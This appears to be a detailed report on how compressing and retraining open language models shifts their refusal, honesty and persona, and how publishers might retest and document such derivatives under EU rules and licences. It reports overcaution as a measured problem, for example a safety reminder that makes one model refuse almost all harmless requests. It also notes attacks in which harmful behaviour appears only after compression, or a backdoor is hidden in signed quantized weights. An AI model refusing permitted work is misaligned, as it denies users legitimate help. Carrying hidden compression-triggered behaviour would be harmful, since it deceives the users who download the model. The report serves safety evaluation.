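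The researchers ran 15 benchmarks on some of these models. The table below shows how each model's scores differ from the original model's, in percentage points. Positive numbers are improvements. The middle column shows resistance to harmful requests, and the last column shows willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Derivative and its training | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
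|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, function calling (v2) | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |

The subject of the training data again does not reliably predict its effect. Code training made the Llama model more willing to answer harmless requests and the Qwen model less willing. All four Qwen derivatives in the study refused more harmless requests than the original, by 20 points on average, including the one finetuned on harmful answers. Function calling and code are common in healing corpora, so similar shifts may occur in healed models, although a compressed model starts from a different point.

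Han and Takahashi measured these scores with a system prompt that told every model to refuse unsafe requests, so that the comparison would be fair. It may have masked changes that would appear under a different prompt. This might explain why a Llama version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests.

One of the larger models in the study, a coding version of Qwen3.5-27B published by continuum-ai, was pruned and retrained. Its model card lists no dataset or safety measure. Its refusal direction is still nearly parallel to the original's, but this is weak evidence that its behaviour is unchanged, because across the 20 derivatives in the study, similarity of direction was only weakly related to how much behaviour had changed. The study's remedy, a small weight patch that strengthens refusal, only partly fitted this model because some of its weight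 matrices no longer had the original shape. Repairs that work for ordinary finetunes may therefore need adjusting for pruned models.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compares 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they were finetuned from. This comparison, too, involves no compression or healing. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A language model judged whether each response violated a principle of medical ethics.

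The medical version violated the principles less often in seven of the 14 pairs. Its rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models and the larger of the two MedGemma models were safer than their originals, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, Aloe and smaller MedGemma models were less safe. Many of the originals had little refusal to lose in this setting, since the Llama models in the study violated the principles in 81% of cases on average.

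Nakao and Takemoto also found that adding a reminder to behave responsibly, meant to make the model safer, raised the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%. Results obtained with one system prompt, such as Han and Takahashi's scores, may therefore not hold with another.

The medical pairs show no overall trend because increases and decreases in individual models largely cancelled out. Someone who deploys a single derivative gets that model's change, not the average. Even if a large survey of healed models found no average effect on refusal, individual models could still have changed.

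## How should a healed model be tested again?

A publisher can measure how healing changed a model by giving the same prompts to three versions: the original, the compressed model before healing, and the healed model. Dhoka and colleagues did this with models small enough for a laptop, but the method works at any size. The hard parts are keeping everything else the same, using enough prompts, and checking whatever grades the answers.

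### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the original refuses 93% of unsafe prompts, the compressed model 70% and the healed model 88%.

| Comparison | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original to compressed | −23 points | Damage from pruning or rounding |
| Compressed to healed | +18 points | Healing as a whole, including its data, loss and settings |
| Original to healed | −5 points | The difference a user gets |

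If the publisher didn't test the middle version, it would see a 5-point loss and might blame healing, which repaired most of the damage. It also needs results from the original, or it could announce an 18-point gain for a model that refuses less than the one the developer tested.

If the publisher rounds the weights after healing, the rounded file is a fourth version to test, and it matters most because users download it. In NVIDIA's experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, rounding erased more than half of a deliberate change in refusal. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) also demonstrates that an attacker can build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression.

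Each format of a healed model needs its own test, because a test of one 4-bit file doesn't cover another. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared several quantized versions of three small chat models with their originals, without any healing. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in 16 bits and with 34.8% in one common 4-bit format. Its behaviour did not shift in Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF format that also uses about 4 bits. The more cautious 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

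### Keeping everything else the same

All versions need the same system prompt and chat template. Some templates insert the current date, and Kaya kept the date constant in Llama's so that runs on different days would be comparable. The versions also need the same limit on answer length, because healing can change how long answers are, and a low limit cuts off more answers from a version that writes longer ones.

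For the main comparison, each model should always choose its most likely next token, since random sampling adds noise. But users normally run models with some randomness, so a second run should use the recommended settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that finetuned Llama models complied with more unsafe requests on average when their answers were sampled with more randomness. The setting made no clear difference for Mistral models.

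The software that runs a model can also change its answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this effect in two models choosing from fixed options on 2,400 questions. Restarting the server, switching to another program, changing how many questions ran together or using a different low-level routine changed between 0 and 0.92% of the choices. Four-bit quantization changed 3.5 to 5.8%, but the gentlest 8-bit format changed only about 1%. A publisher who runs the original in one program and the healed model in another could therefore mistake a small software effect for an effect of healing.

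Written answers are less stable than choices from a list, because one different word near the start can change everything after it. Kaya tested 8-bit versions that predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals. The judge's label still changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. Kaya made the test sensitive by forcing each answer to begin compliantly, so ordinary prompts may produce fewer changes. An 8-bit version of the original model is easy to make and can serve as a control. If the healed model's answers change no more than the control's, there is little reason to attribute the changes to healing.

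### What to measure

The report should give the refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts separately, because an average can hide a large fall in both, as it did for the pruned Qwen model. It should also label whether compliant answers to unsafe prompts are actually harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored finetuned models on both compliance and harmfulness and found that compliance was generally higher. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. Fraser and colleagues found that, on requests for hate speech, finetuning made Mistral's compliant answers more toxic, while Llama complied more often without much change in toxicity.

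Testers can check how firmly a model refuses by writing the first few tokens of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Kaya found that when eight tokens were supplied, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original. The same 4-bit model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts when no opening was supplied. Anyone with the weights can remove refusals more directly, so the value of this test is that it can reveal weakened refusal before ordinary prompts do.

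For honesty, the test should include common misconceptions, factual questions with known answers and questions that have no answer. A judge labels each written answer as correct, wrong or declined. The publisher should report separately how often the model declines answerable and unanswerable questions, since a model that declines everything would otherwise look honest. If the healed model gets a question wrong that the original got right, asking it directly about the underlying fact helps show whether it has lost the knowledge.

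To test persona, the tester can compare the median length of answers to the same ordinary requests, and ask for the model's name and maker in several wordings, with and without the default system prompt. For flattery, the tester asks each question twice, with the user favouring opposite opinions, and counts how often the answer changes to agree. A reader has to judge tone, comparing the two models' answers side by side, in random order and without labels. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, and a publisher may want shorter or cooler answers, so the aim is to describe the change.

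The last measure is the number of individual answers that flip. If b prompts go from refusal to compliance, c go the other way, and there are n prompts in all, then

net shift towards compliance = (b − c) / n

share of answers that flip = (b + c) / n

A small net change can hide many flips. In the larger of the two models that Blagojevich and Sunderland studied, 4-bit quantization lowered the number of correct answers by only six out of 31,275, but 436 answers got worse and 430 got better. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) divides the number of refusals lost by the number of prompts the original model refused. That figure is easy to understand, but it leaves out refusals gained. Unstable answers flip in both directions, so publishers should give both counts.

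### How many prompts are enough

A refusal rate from 100 prompts is imprecise. If a model refuses k of n prompts, an approximate 95% interval for its true rate is

p̃ ± 1.96 · √( p̃(1 − p̃) / (n + 3.84) ), where p̃ = (k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

For 93 refusals out of 100, p̃ is 0.914 and the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. For 92 refusals, it runs from about 85% to 96%. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so Quasar's scores of 92% and 93% are statistically indistinguishable.

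Comparing answers prompt by prompt is more sensitive, because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose answers flipped between refusal and compliance. If healing had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Six flips would then all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time, so six is the fewest flips that can reach the usual 5% level.

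Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out how many prompts such a comparison needs. Let p₁ be the share of all prompts that flip to compliance and p₂ the share that flip to refusal. Then

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ (p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ − p₂)² ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 7% flip to compliance and 2% to refusal, this gives

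N = 7.85 × (0.09 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 275

A slightly fuller version of the formula gives about 280 prompts. With that many, the publisher would expect about 20 flips to compliance and 6 to refusal, which would be clear evidence of a change. With 100 prompts, it would expect about 7 and 2, which would not be clear evidence.

Testing the models on separate sets of prompts would take almost twice as many prompts per model, about 540 if the original refuses 93%. Kotawala found a similar saving on public leaderboards, where the paired method needed less than half as many questions in the median case. Kotawala also warns against using a calculator meant for unpaired tests, as several common ones are, and multiplying its result by one minus the correlation between the two models' answers. This gives only about half the required number, so here it would give about 130 prompts.

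Detecting smaller changes takes far more prompts. If 4% of responses flip to compliance and 2% flip to refusal, the publisher needs nearly 1,200 prompts to detect the difference. Translations or rewordings of one request don't count as separate prompts, because a model tends to respond to them alike.

A publisher who wants to describe refusal as unchanged should choose a tolerable difference in advance and show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within it, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Kaya used a margin of 5 percentage points and required the 90% interval to fall within it. With 280 prompts and 9% of answers flipping, half in each direction, the interval would extend about 3 points either side of zero, so the model would pass.

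These calculations apply to one set of weights and are of little use for predicting the next run of the same recipe. Fraser and colleagues finetuned a small Llama five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the models complied with 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often worsened early in finetuning and recovered later, so an earlier or later checkpoint is also a different model. A publisher who reruns the healing, even to fix something minor, has to repeat the test.

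### When the judge is wrong

Publishers with hundreds of answers to label usually rely on a guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested how well a guard measures changes caused by finetuning. They finetuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Then they gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and had Alibaba's Qwen3Guard label the answers.

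The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs, with no detectable change in English. It rose just as much when the researchers left Korean out of the training data. An English-only test would have missed the increase, and so would a test of only the training languages when Korean wasn't one of them.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs, without knowing which came from the finetuned model. The figures for unsafe answers are weighted to represent all 291 requests.

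| Who judged the Korean answers | Rise after finetuning |
|---|---|
| Guard, harmful requests | 14.1 points |
| First outside reader | 6.0 points |
| Second outside reader | 10.4 points |
| Third outside reader | 9.6 points |
| Guard, harmless requests (average of three runs) | 5.5 points |

All three readers confirmed the rise, but at only about 40 to 75% of the guard's figure. The guard may have been reacting partly to a change in style, since it also flagged more answers to harmless requests after finetuning (last row). But those requests are deliberately worded to sound dangerous, and nobody read the answers, so some of the flags could be correct. One of the researchers also read answers blind and marked 11 of 145 as unsafe after finetuning, compared with 5 before. This increase could be due to chance, and more prompts might have settled whether it was.

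Judges can also miss harm. Kaya compared a general language model's labels with the researcher's own on Qwen2.5-3B's answers to prompts with forced openings. The researcher labeled the answers without knowing which version had written each one. The judge labeled 21.1% as harmful and the researcher 38.3%. Many answers began with a warning, started to comply and then hit the 128-token limit. The researcher counted those as harmful, while the judge tended to count an answer only if it included the harmful content itself. Since one judge counted too much harm and another too little, publishers can't correct for judges with a fixed adjustment.

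Incoherent answers cause a different error, which is especially relevant to healing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Meta's Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. For the version with the best science score, the apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

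A badly compressed model can produce gibberish. If the judge counts gibberish as unsafe, compression will seem to have destroyed refusal and healing will seem to have restored it, even though only the model's ability to write coherent sentences changed. Phrase matching has the same problem. The judge therefore needs a separate "incoherent" label, which Kaya used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting the perplexity of the answers under another language model. Perplexity rises when text stops making sense.

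The most efficient human check concentrates on pairs in which the judge labelled one answer harmful and the other not. Kaya read all of these pairs, plus 25 random pairs in which the judge had labelled both answers harmful and 25 in which it had labelled neither harmful. Weighting the random pairs by the number they represent gives an estimate for the whole test. The reader should be fluent in the language and should not know which model wrote which answer.

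### What the SafeTune library measures

Publishers don't have to write all of these tests themselves. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing refusal after finetuning. By default, it tests refusal on seven sets of harmful prompts and averages the seven rates.

| Test set | Prompts | Judge |
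|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Its own trained classifier |
| WildJailbreak | 500 | WildGuard, a guard model |
| AdvBench | 520 | Matching refusal phrases |
| SORRY-Bench | 450 | Its own trained classifier |
| HEx-PHI | 200 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| OR-Bench, harmful part | 655 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| AILuminate | 1,290 | Llama 3.1 8B |

SafeTune reports over-refusal separately, using 1,320 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous, so refusing them doesn't raise a model's safety score. The library also tests ordinary ability, but its default suite does not cover truthfulness or persona.

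Seth and colleagues used it on 16 uncompressed models that they had finetuned on mathematics, code, medicine, law or general instructions. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of them. The drops ranged from 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points, and both extremes came from training on code, in different models.

The seven sets can give very different results. One medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts but only 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. Part of that gap may come from the judges, because AdvBench detects refusals by matching phrases and would miss unfamiliar wording. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found conflicting results even with a single judge. After training on school mathematics, their Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench and less safe on another set of harmful prompts. A publisher should therefore choose the sets before seeing any scores and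 report the result for each one.

General tests can also miss the risks of a particular use. In one case study, Seth and colleagues finetuned a model to assess loan applications, and its refusal of general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. On prompts about discriminatory lending, however, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, in which case the number of such answers rose from 16 to 23. That increase would justify a larger test, but 24 prompts would be too few for a precise estimate.

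SafeTune can repair models as well as test them. One repair raised the average refusal rate of a Llama model finetuned on code from 13.6% to 99.1%, above the 78.1% measured before finetuning. The comparison of repairs does not include over-refusal rates, so the repaired model may simply refuse too much.

### A short test and a fuller one

A publisher with one GPU can run a useful test in an afternoon. A company whose model has many users or can do dangerous work should do more. The table lists a suggested minimum for each.

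| | Short test | Fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Original, compressed, healed, and the final file if different | The same, with every released format and an 8-bit control |
| Unsafe prompts | 300, from at least two public sets | About 4,000, plus jailbreaks and forced openings |
| Harmless prompts | 250 that sound dangerous | About 1,300, plus ordinary requests |
| Honesty | 200 questions, half of them unanswerable | 1,000 or more, with follow-up questions |
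| Persona | 50 prompts for length, identity and flattery | Several hundred, with blind comparisons of tone |
| Languages | The main language of its users | Every language the publisher supports |
| Longer tasks | None | Conversations and tasks with software tools |
| Human check | One reader, all refusal flips and 50 other pairs | At least two blind readers per language |

The short test gives 800 prompts to each of three versions of the model, producing 2,400 answers, or about a million tokens at an average of 400 per answer. Nikkumbh and colleagues measured 142 tokens per second for their 3.35-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU, so the test would take about two hours at that speed. Their cloud computing cost $39.60 for 26 GPU hours, or about $1.50 an hour. Even with a judge and a more expensive GPU, testing a model of that size should cost less than $10. Testing a model twenty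 times larger might cost $100 to $200.

Reading the answers also takes little time. One of the Korean readers marked 640 answers in at most 72 to 101 minutes. If 9% of the refusal answers flip, the short test requires reading about 80 pairs, or 160 answers. That would take less than half an hour at the same pace, though a careful reader might take an hour.

The fuller test would probably cost a few thousand dollars for a large model, mostly to pay readers in several languages. Tests with software tools could add much more to the cost, but they matter for coding models like Quasar, because the model it was made from refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. A short test would not reveal that kind of weakness, and it would often miss a change in refusal of less than 5 points.

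If the healed model fails, the publisher can add safety examples or use one of the repairs described earlier, then rerun the whole test. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed five copies of 47 of the original model's refusals into the training data. In the two runs they used for this comparison, this lowered the flagged share of Korean answers to 6.2%, compared with 15.5% and 18.9% after ordinary finetuning. But refusal of harmless English prompts rose to about 15%, from 9.6% in the original model.

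### Is it practical to retest every derivative?

The strongest practical objection to retesting is that public repositories hold too many derivatives, a large share of them made by volunteers, for anyone to run even the short test on them all.

Neither text-prediction ability nor the size of the weight change is a reliable shortcut for retesting a model's behavior. When Kaya scaled the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B to half its real size, the model's ability to predict text hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the format that most damaged text prediction caused no significant change in the test with forced openings. Randomly shuffled rounding errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. Nikkumbh and colleagues likewise detected no rise in flagged Korean answers after random weight changes as large as those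 from finetuning.

The objection is weaker for healed models than for derivatives in general. Anyone who heals a model already has the compressed version and the hardware to run it, and usually runs several capability benchmarks before release. A few hundred more prompts add little to that work. Most derivatives made without healing come from automatic conversion. A publisher may produce dozens of these files in a day, so the short test would be a real burden.

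Publishers can also share some of the testing. One group could publish the original model's answers to a standard set of prompts, and everyone who compresses that model could compare their version's answers with those. Software differences would add some noise, so anyone who found a small change would need to rerun the original locally. But test results for a healed model apply only to identical files, which different publishers rarely offer.

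A few large publishers account for many of the downloads, so they could cover many users by testing their own files. A volunteer whose healed model has a few dozen downloads could reasonably test only the original and final files, using only the unsafe and harmless prompts. This would show whether the final model still refuses what the original refused, but not whether compression or healing caused a change.

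## What record should accompany a healed model, and who is responsible for it?

Test results help users only if they can tell which files were tested and how those files were made. An outsider can sometimes work this out for a model that was only quantized, but the publisher of a healed model usually has to write it down.

### What a rebuild can check

An outsider can check a plainly quantized file by downloading the original weights, running the same rounding program and comparing the result with the published file, tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model). Patodiya used this method to show that five useless files in Ollama's library were exact roundings of the developers' weights.

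Many quantized files are harder to rebuild because more went into them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the quantized file Q as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the rounding program and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the format of each tensor, C is the calibration data, and M covers other parts such as the chat template. E is the environment, meaning the program's version, the compiler and its settings, and the processor. Of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined, none recorded enough of this for an exact rebuild. The weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but the GGUF format has no field for the environment, and only 19 model cards gave even the version of the rounding program.

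The environment matters because computers round the results of arithmetic. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 the first way and 0.0088 the second. Real differences are far smaller, but they occasionally change the scale used for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

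Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories. They could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files from the model cards alone. When they also matched the compiler setting and the format of each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on one type of processor. But they could not recreate the calibration data, even from the same text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using their own version changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself.

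Healing is much harder to repeat because each of several hundred weight updates depends on the one before, so a tiny difference at the start can grow. An exact repeat needs the same data in the same order, the same code, settings and random seeds, and probably the same hardware. An outsider could not begin to repeat the process for Hypernova-60B, because Multiverse's compression method is proprietary.

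The company's own experiments show that an incomplete description of a run can make its results hard to explain. In the side experiment with quantization-aware training, Ryskulov and colleagues list two runs with the same learning rate, sequence length and software for distributing work across machines. One scored 69.2% on graduate-level science questions and the other 65.7%. The gap is seven questions out of 198, which could be due to chance or to settings missing from the list.

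Anyone can still check the last stage of some releases by rebuilding it. If a publisher heals a model in 16 bits, publishes those weights and then rounds them, others can repeat the rounding and compare the results. But the W in the formula is then the healed model, so a perfect match shows only that the publisher rounded the weights as claimed. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker who hides harmful behaviour in the full-precision weights would pass the same check.

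Tests are easier to repeat than training. A user who cannot reproduce the healing run can still run the publisher's test prompts on the published weights and check whether the refusal rate matches the reported one. A good record should therefore make repeatable tests its first priority, then describe the training in enough detail to help explain the results.

### A usable record

The table lists the fields a record needs. The second column contains what Ryskulov and colleagues report about healing Hypernova-60B, and the third is a complete entry for an imaginary model with 8 billion parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

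| Field | Hypernova-60B, from the paper | Imaginary 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | GPT-OSS 120B, no hash | Name, version and hash of every file |
| Compression | Proprietary method, 120B to 60B, then 4 bits | Layers 21 to 28 of 32 removed; hash of the pruned weights, which stay available |
| Objective | KL divergence from the teacher, in two stages | KL divergence from the teacher |
| Teacher | GPT-OSS 120B, top 100 tokens per position | The source weights, with their default system prompt |
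| Corpus | NVIDIA Nemotron data and SmolTalk 2 | 20,000 prompts from a named version of a public dataset |
| Safety share | Some, amount not given | 5% of prompts, half of which the original refuses |
| Tokens | Second stage: 400 steps of 64 sequences of up to 32,000; first stage not given | 10 million, one pass |
| Learning rate and software | 0.000005; FSDP2 on eight machines; no seed | 0.0001; seed 7; link to the exact code |
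| Weights trained | All but embeddings, normalisation layers and parts of attention | LoRA of rank 8 on attention, merged afterwards |
| Later edits | Further training, not described | Rounded to 4 bits; program version, compiler setting and calibration file given |
| Unsafe prompts refused (of 300) | Not given | Original 93%, pruned 70%, healed 88%, final file 87% |
| Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | Not given | Original 4%, pruned 3%, healed 5%, final file 5% |
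| Other tests | Nine capability benchmarks, on weights that differ from the release | Honesty, persona and capability, with all prompts and answers |
| Release | Name only | Hash of every file, signed by the publisher |

Ryskulov and colleagues describe their method in more detail than most publishers of derivatives. But the gaps include the safety share and the later training, the entries that matter most for refusal.

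Outsiders can check some entries in a record without repeating the training. If the imaginary publisher keeps the pruned and healed 16-bit weights online, anyone can subtract one set from the other. Tensors the publisher claims to have left alone should be identical in both. In the attention matrices, the difference should have a rank of at most 8, apart from rounding error, because it is the product of two thin matrices. A higher rank, or a change in a tensor listed as untouched, would show that the record is wrong or that somebody edited the model again.

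The corpus is much harder to check. An outsider can count the safety examples in a public dataset but cannot easily confirm that the publisher trained on that dataset and nothing else. Outsiders must also largely trust the publisher when the record lists "none" under later edits.

Hashes are necessary because names don't identify models reliably. Patodiya found that one file in Ollama's library was identical to two uploads on Hugging Face with unrelated names. A third upload had the same tensors but a different file hash, so only comparing the tensors revealed the match. Listing a hash for each tensor as well as each file would make such copies easy to find. A test of one copy would then apply to every copy with the same chat template and settings.

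The record should use fixed fields instead of free text. Han and Takahashi needed a language model to find out what model cards documented. With fixed fields, a short program could have counted the answers.

### What existing tools can hold and prove

Most of this record would fit into tools that publishers already use. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the model a derivative came from, and the site uses this to draw a family tree of models. The link names a repository but not an exact version of its weights, so a healed model could list the right parent even though the parent's files had changed since the healing. The site also calculates hashes of large files, so adding them to a record takes little work.

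CycloneDX and SPDX, two general formats for listing software components, also cover AI. CycloneDX can list a model's ancestors, datasets and performance results, and SPDX has fields for training information, hyperparameters, metrics and known limitations. Either could hold the hypothetical record above, with refusal rates entered as metrics. But neither format requires publishers to report those rates, and a valid file can contain false or empty answers.

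Signatures deal with a different problem by letting users confirm who signed a model's files and that nobody has changed them since. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) uses Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher's computer hashes every file in a release and signs the list of hashes. A user's computer can then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed list.

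A signature on the weights does not show where they came from or how the model behaves. Liu and Tsai note that someone who plants a backdoor in a quantized model can still sign it validly. An honest publisher can also sign a healed model without knowing that it has stopped refusing. Signing the record together with the weights is more useful because the publisher can't quietly change the reported results later. Anyone who reruns the tests can then hold the publisher to those results.

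Liu and Tsai also examined a draft standard for recording a model's history, which individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, along with a permitted error for each layer. The error limit suits healing less well than rounding, because rounding should change every layer only slightly, while healing is meant to move the weights and a harmful change can be small. None of the specifications they examined requires a publisher to link a quantized file to its calibration data. For a healed model, the lack of a link to the training corpus would be a similar but larger gap.

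Trusted execution environments could eventually provide stronger proof of how a model was healed. Each is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If healing took place inside one, the statement could link the compressed weights and the corpus to the healed model without anyone repeating the run. Users would still have to trust the hardware's maker and test the model, since an accurate record of the training does not show how it affected refusal.

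### European rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and its testing, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. If training took more than 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk.

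It is less obvious whether someone who heals a model becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act supports the view that they do, since under the Act a modified model may be a new model, and anyone who develops a model and places it on the market is a provider.

The Commission reads the Act more narrowly, so that a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

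The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If Meta retrains a quantized Llama, its existing provider duties still cover the model. An outsider who does the same normally takes on no provider duties.

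Enforcement changed in 2026, but the one-third threshold for modifiers apparently did not. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), from April, still gives the threshold as one third, and the summary of the Act's July amendments in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the rule for modifiers. The Commission's AI Office has since published further answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under these answers, obligations may change with the level of modification and with who controls the resulting system, but it mentions no new threshold.

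### How far healing falls below the threshold

The healing of Hypernova-60B shows how high this threshold is. The second stage ran for 400 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 32,768 tokens:

400 × 64 × 32,768 ≈ 0.84 billion tokens

This is an upper limit, because some sequences may have been shorter. It is less than 0.1% of a pretraining run on a trillion tokens. For a model of constant size, a third of that run would be about 333 billion tokens, or 400 times the number used in healing.

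The result is similar in arithmetic operations. A common estimate is 6 operations per parameter for each token in training, and 2 for each token that a model only reads. Counting all 60 billion parameters of the student and all 120 billion of the teacher gives

6 × 60 billion + 2 × 120 billion = 600 billion operations per token

and about 5 × 10²⁰ operations for the whole stage. The lowest fallback limit, a third of 10²³, is 66 times higher. The true figure is much lower still, because these are mixture-of-experts models and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The estimate leaves out the first healing stage, whose length Ryskulov and colleagues do not report. To reach even the lowest limit, that stage would have needed over 50 billion tokens.

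The European Commission knows that few modifications qualify. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to spare most developers an excessive burden. Such a rule makes sense because people can estimate compute before training, without running any tests, and a fixed number is easier to apply than a judgment about behaviour.

But the amount of compute is a poor predictor of how healing will affect refusal. Dhoka and colleagues healed the pruned Qwen model with and without safety data, using the same number of tokens each time, so both runs would fall on the same side of any compute limit. Pruning can also weaken refusal without any training compute.

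Compute is also hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the compute-based rules it reviews comes with an independent technical way to confirm reported training compute or to detect finetuning and distillation that get around a threshold. A regulator would mostly have to rely on the figure the modifier reports.

In principle, the Commission could treat a small modification as significant, because its guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and use compute only as an indication. The loss of refusal might count as a change in systemic risk if the original model posed such a risk. For smaller models, the loss of refusal doesn't clearly fit any of the three changes the Commission lists.

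### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

An outside study for the Commission's research service examined a more direct test. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Their preferred method scores the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

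d = Σ |original score − modified score|

If d exceeds some limit, the modified model could count as new. The researchers leave the limit open as a policy choice.

This measure would miss the changes that matter most here. A healed model that kept its original capability scores but refused half as often would have d = 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the comparison but leave this to future work. Refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts would be an obvious first addition.

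They list finetuning, pruning and quantization among the alterations that can change a model's behaviour. The list does not include steering a model's internal signals while it runs, because steering does not change the weights. On that view, the steering that Multiverse used to reduce political refusals in Quasar 1.1 would not be a modification of the model. A record for an online service should therefore describe both the training and anything the company adds while the model runs.

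Even a healed model above the compute threshold might be released without public refusal results. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. If the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk, the Commission exempts its provider from the technical documentation, which would include test results. The provider still has to publish a summary of the new training data, so users would learn something about the healing corpus but not how it affected the model.

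### What licences require

Licences can impose duties regardless of how much compute was used. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Multiverse also used for Hypernova. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them prominently as changed. Google's terms for Gemma 3 contain a similar requirement. Meta's licences for Llama 3 instead require a "Built with Llama" notice and a model name that starts with "Llama", and the MIT licence requires only that people keep the original copyright and licence notice.

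A publisher can satisfy the Apache requirement by writing "we modified these files", without mentioning pruning, the healing corpus or any tests, so licence notices are a poor substitute for the record above.

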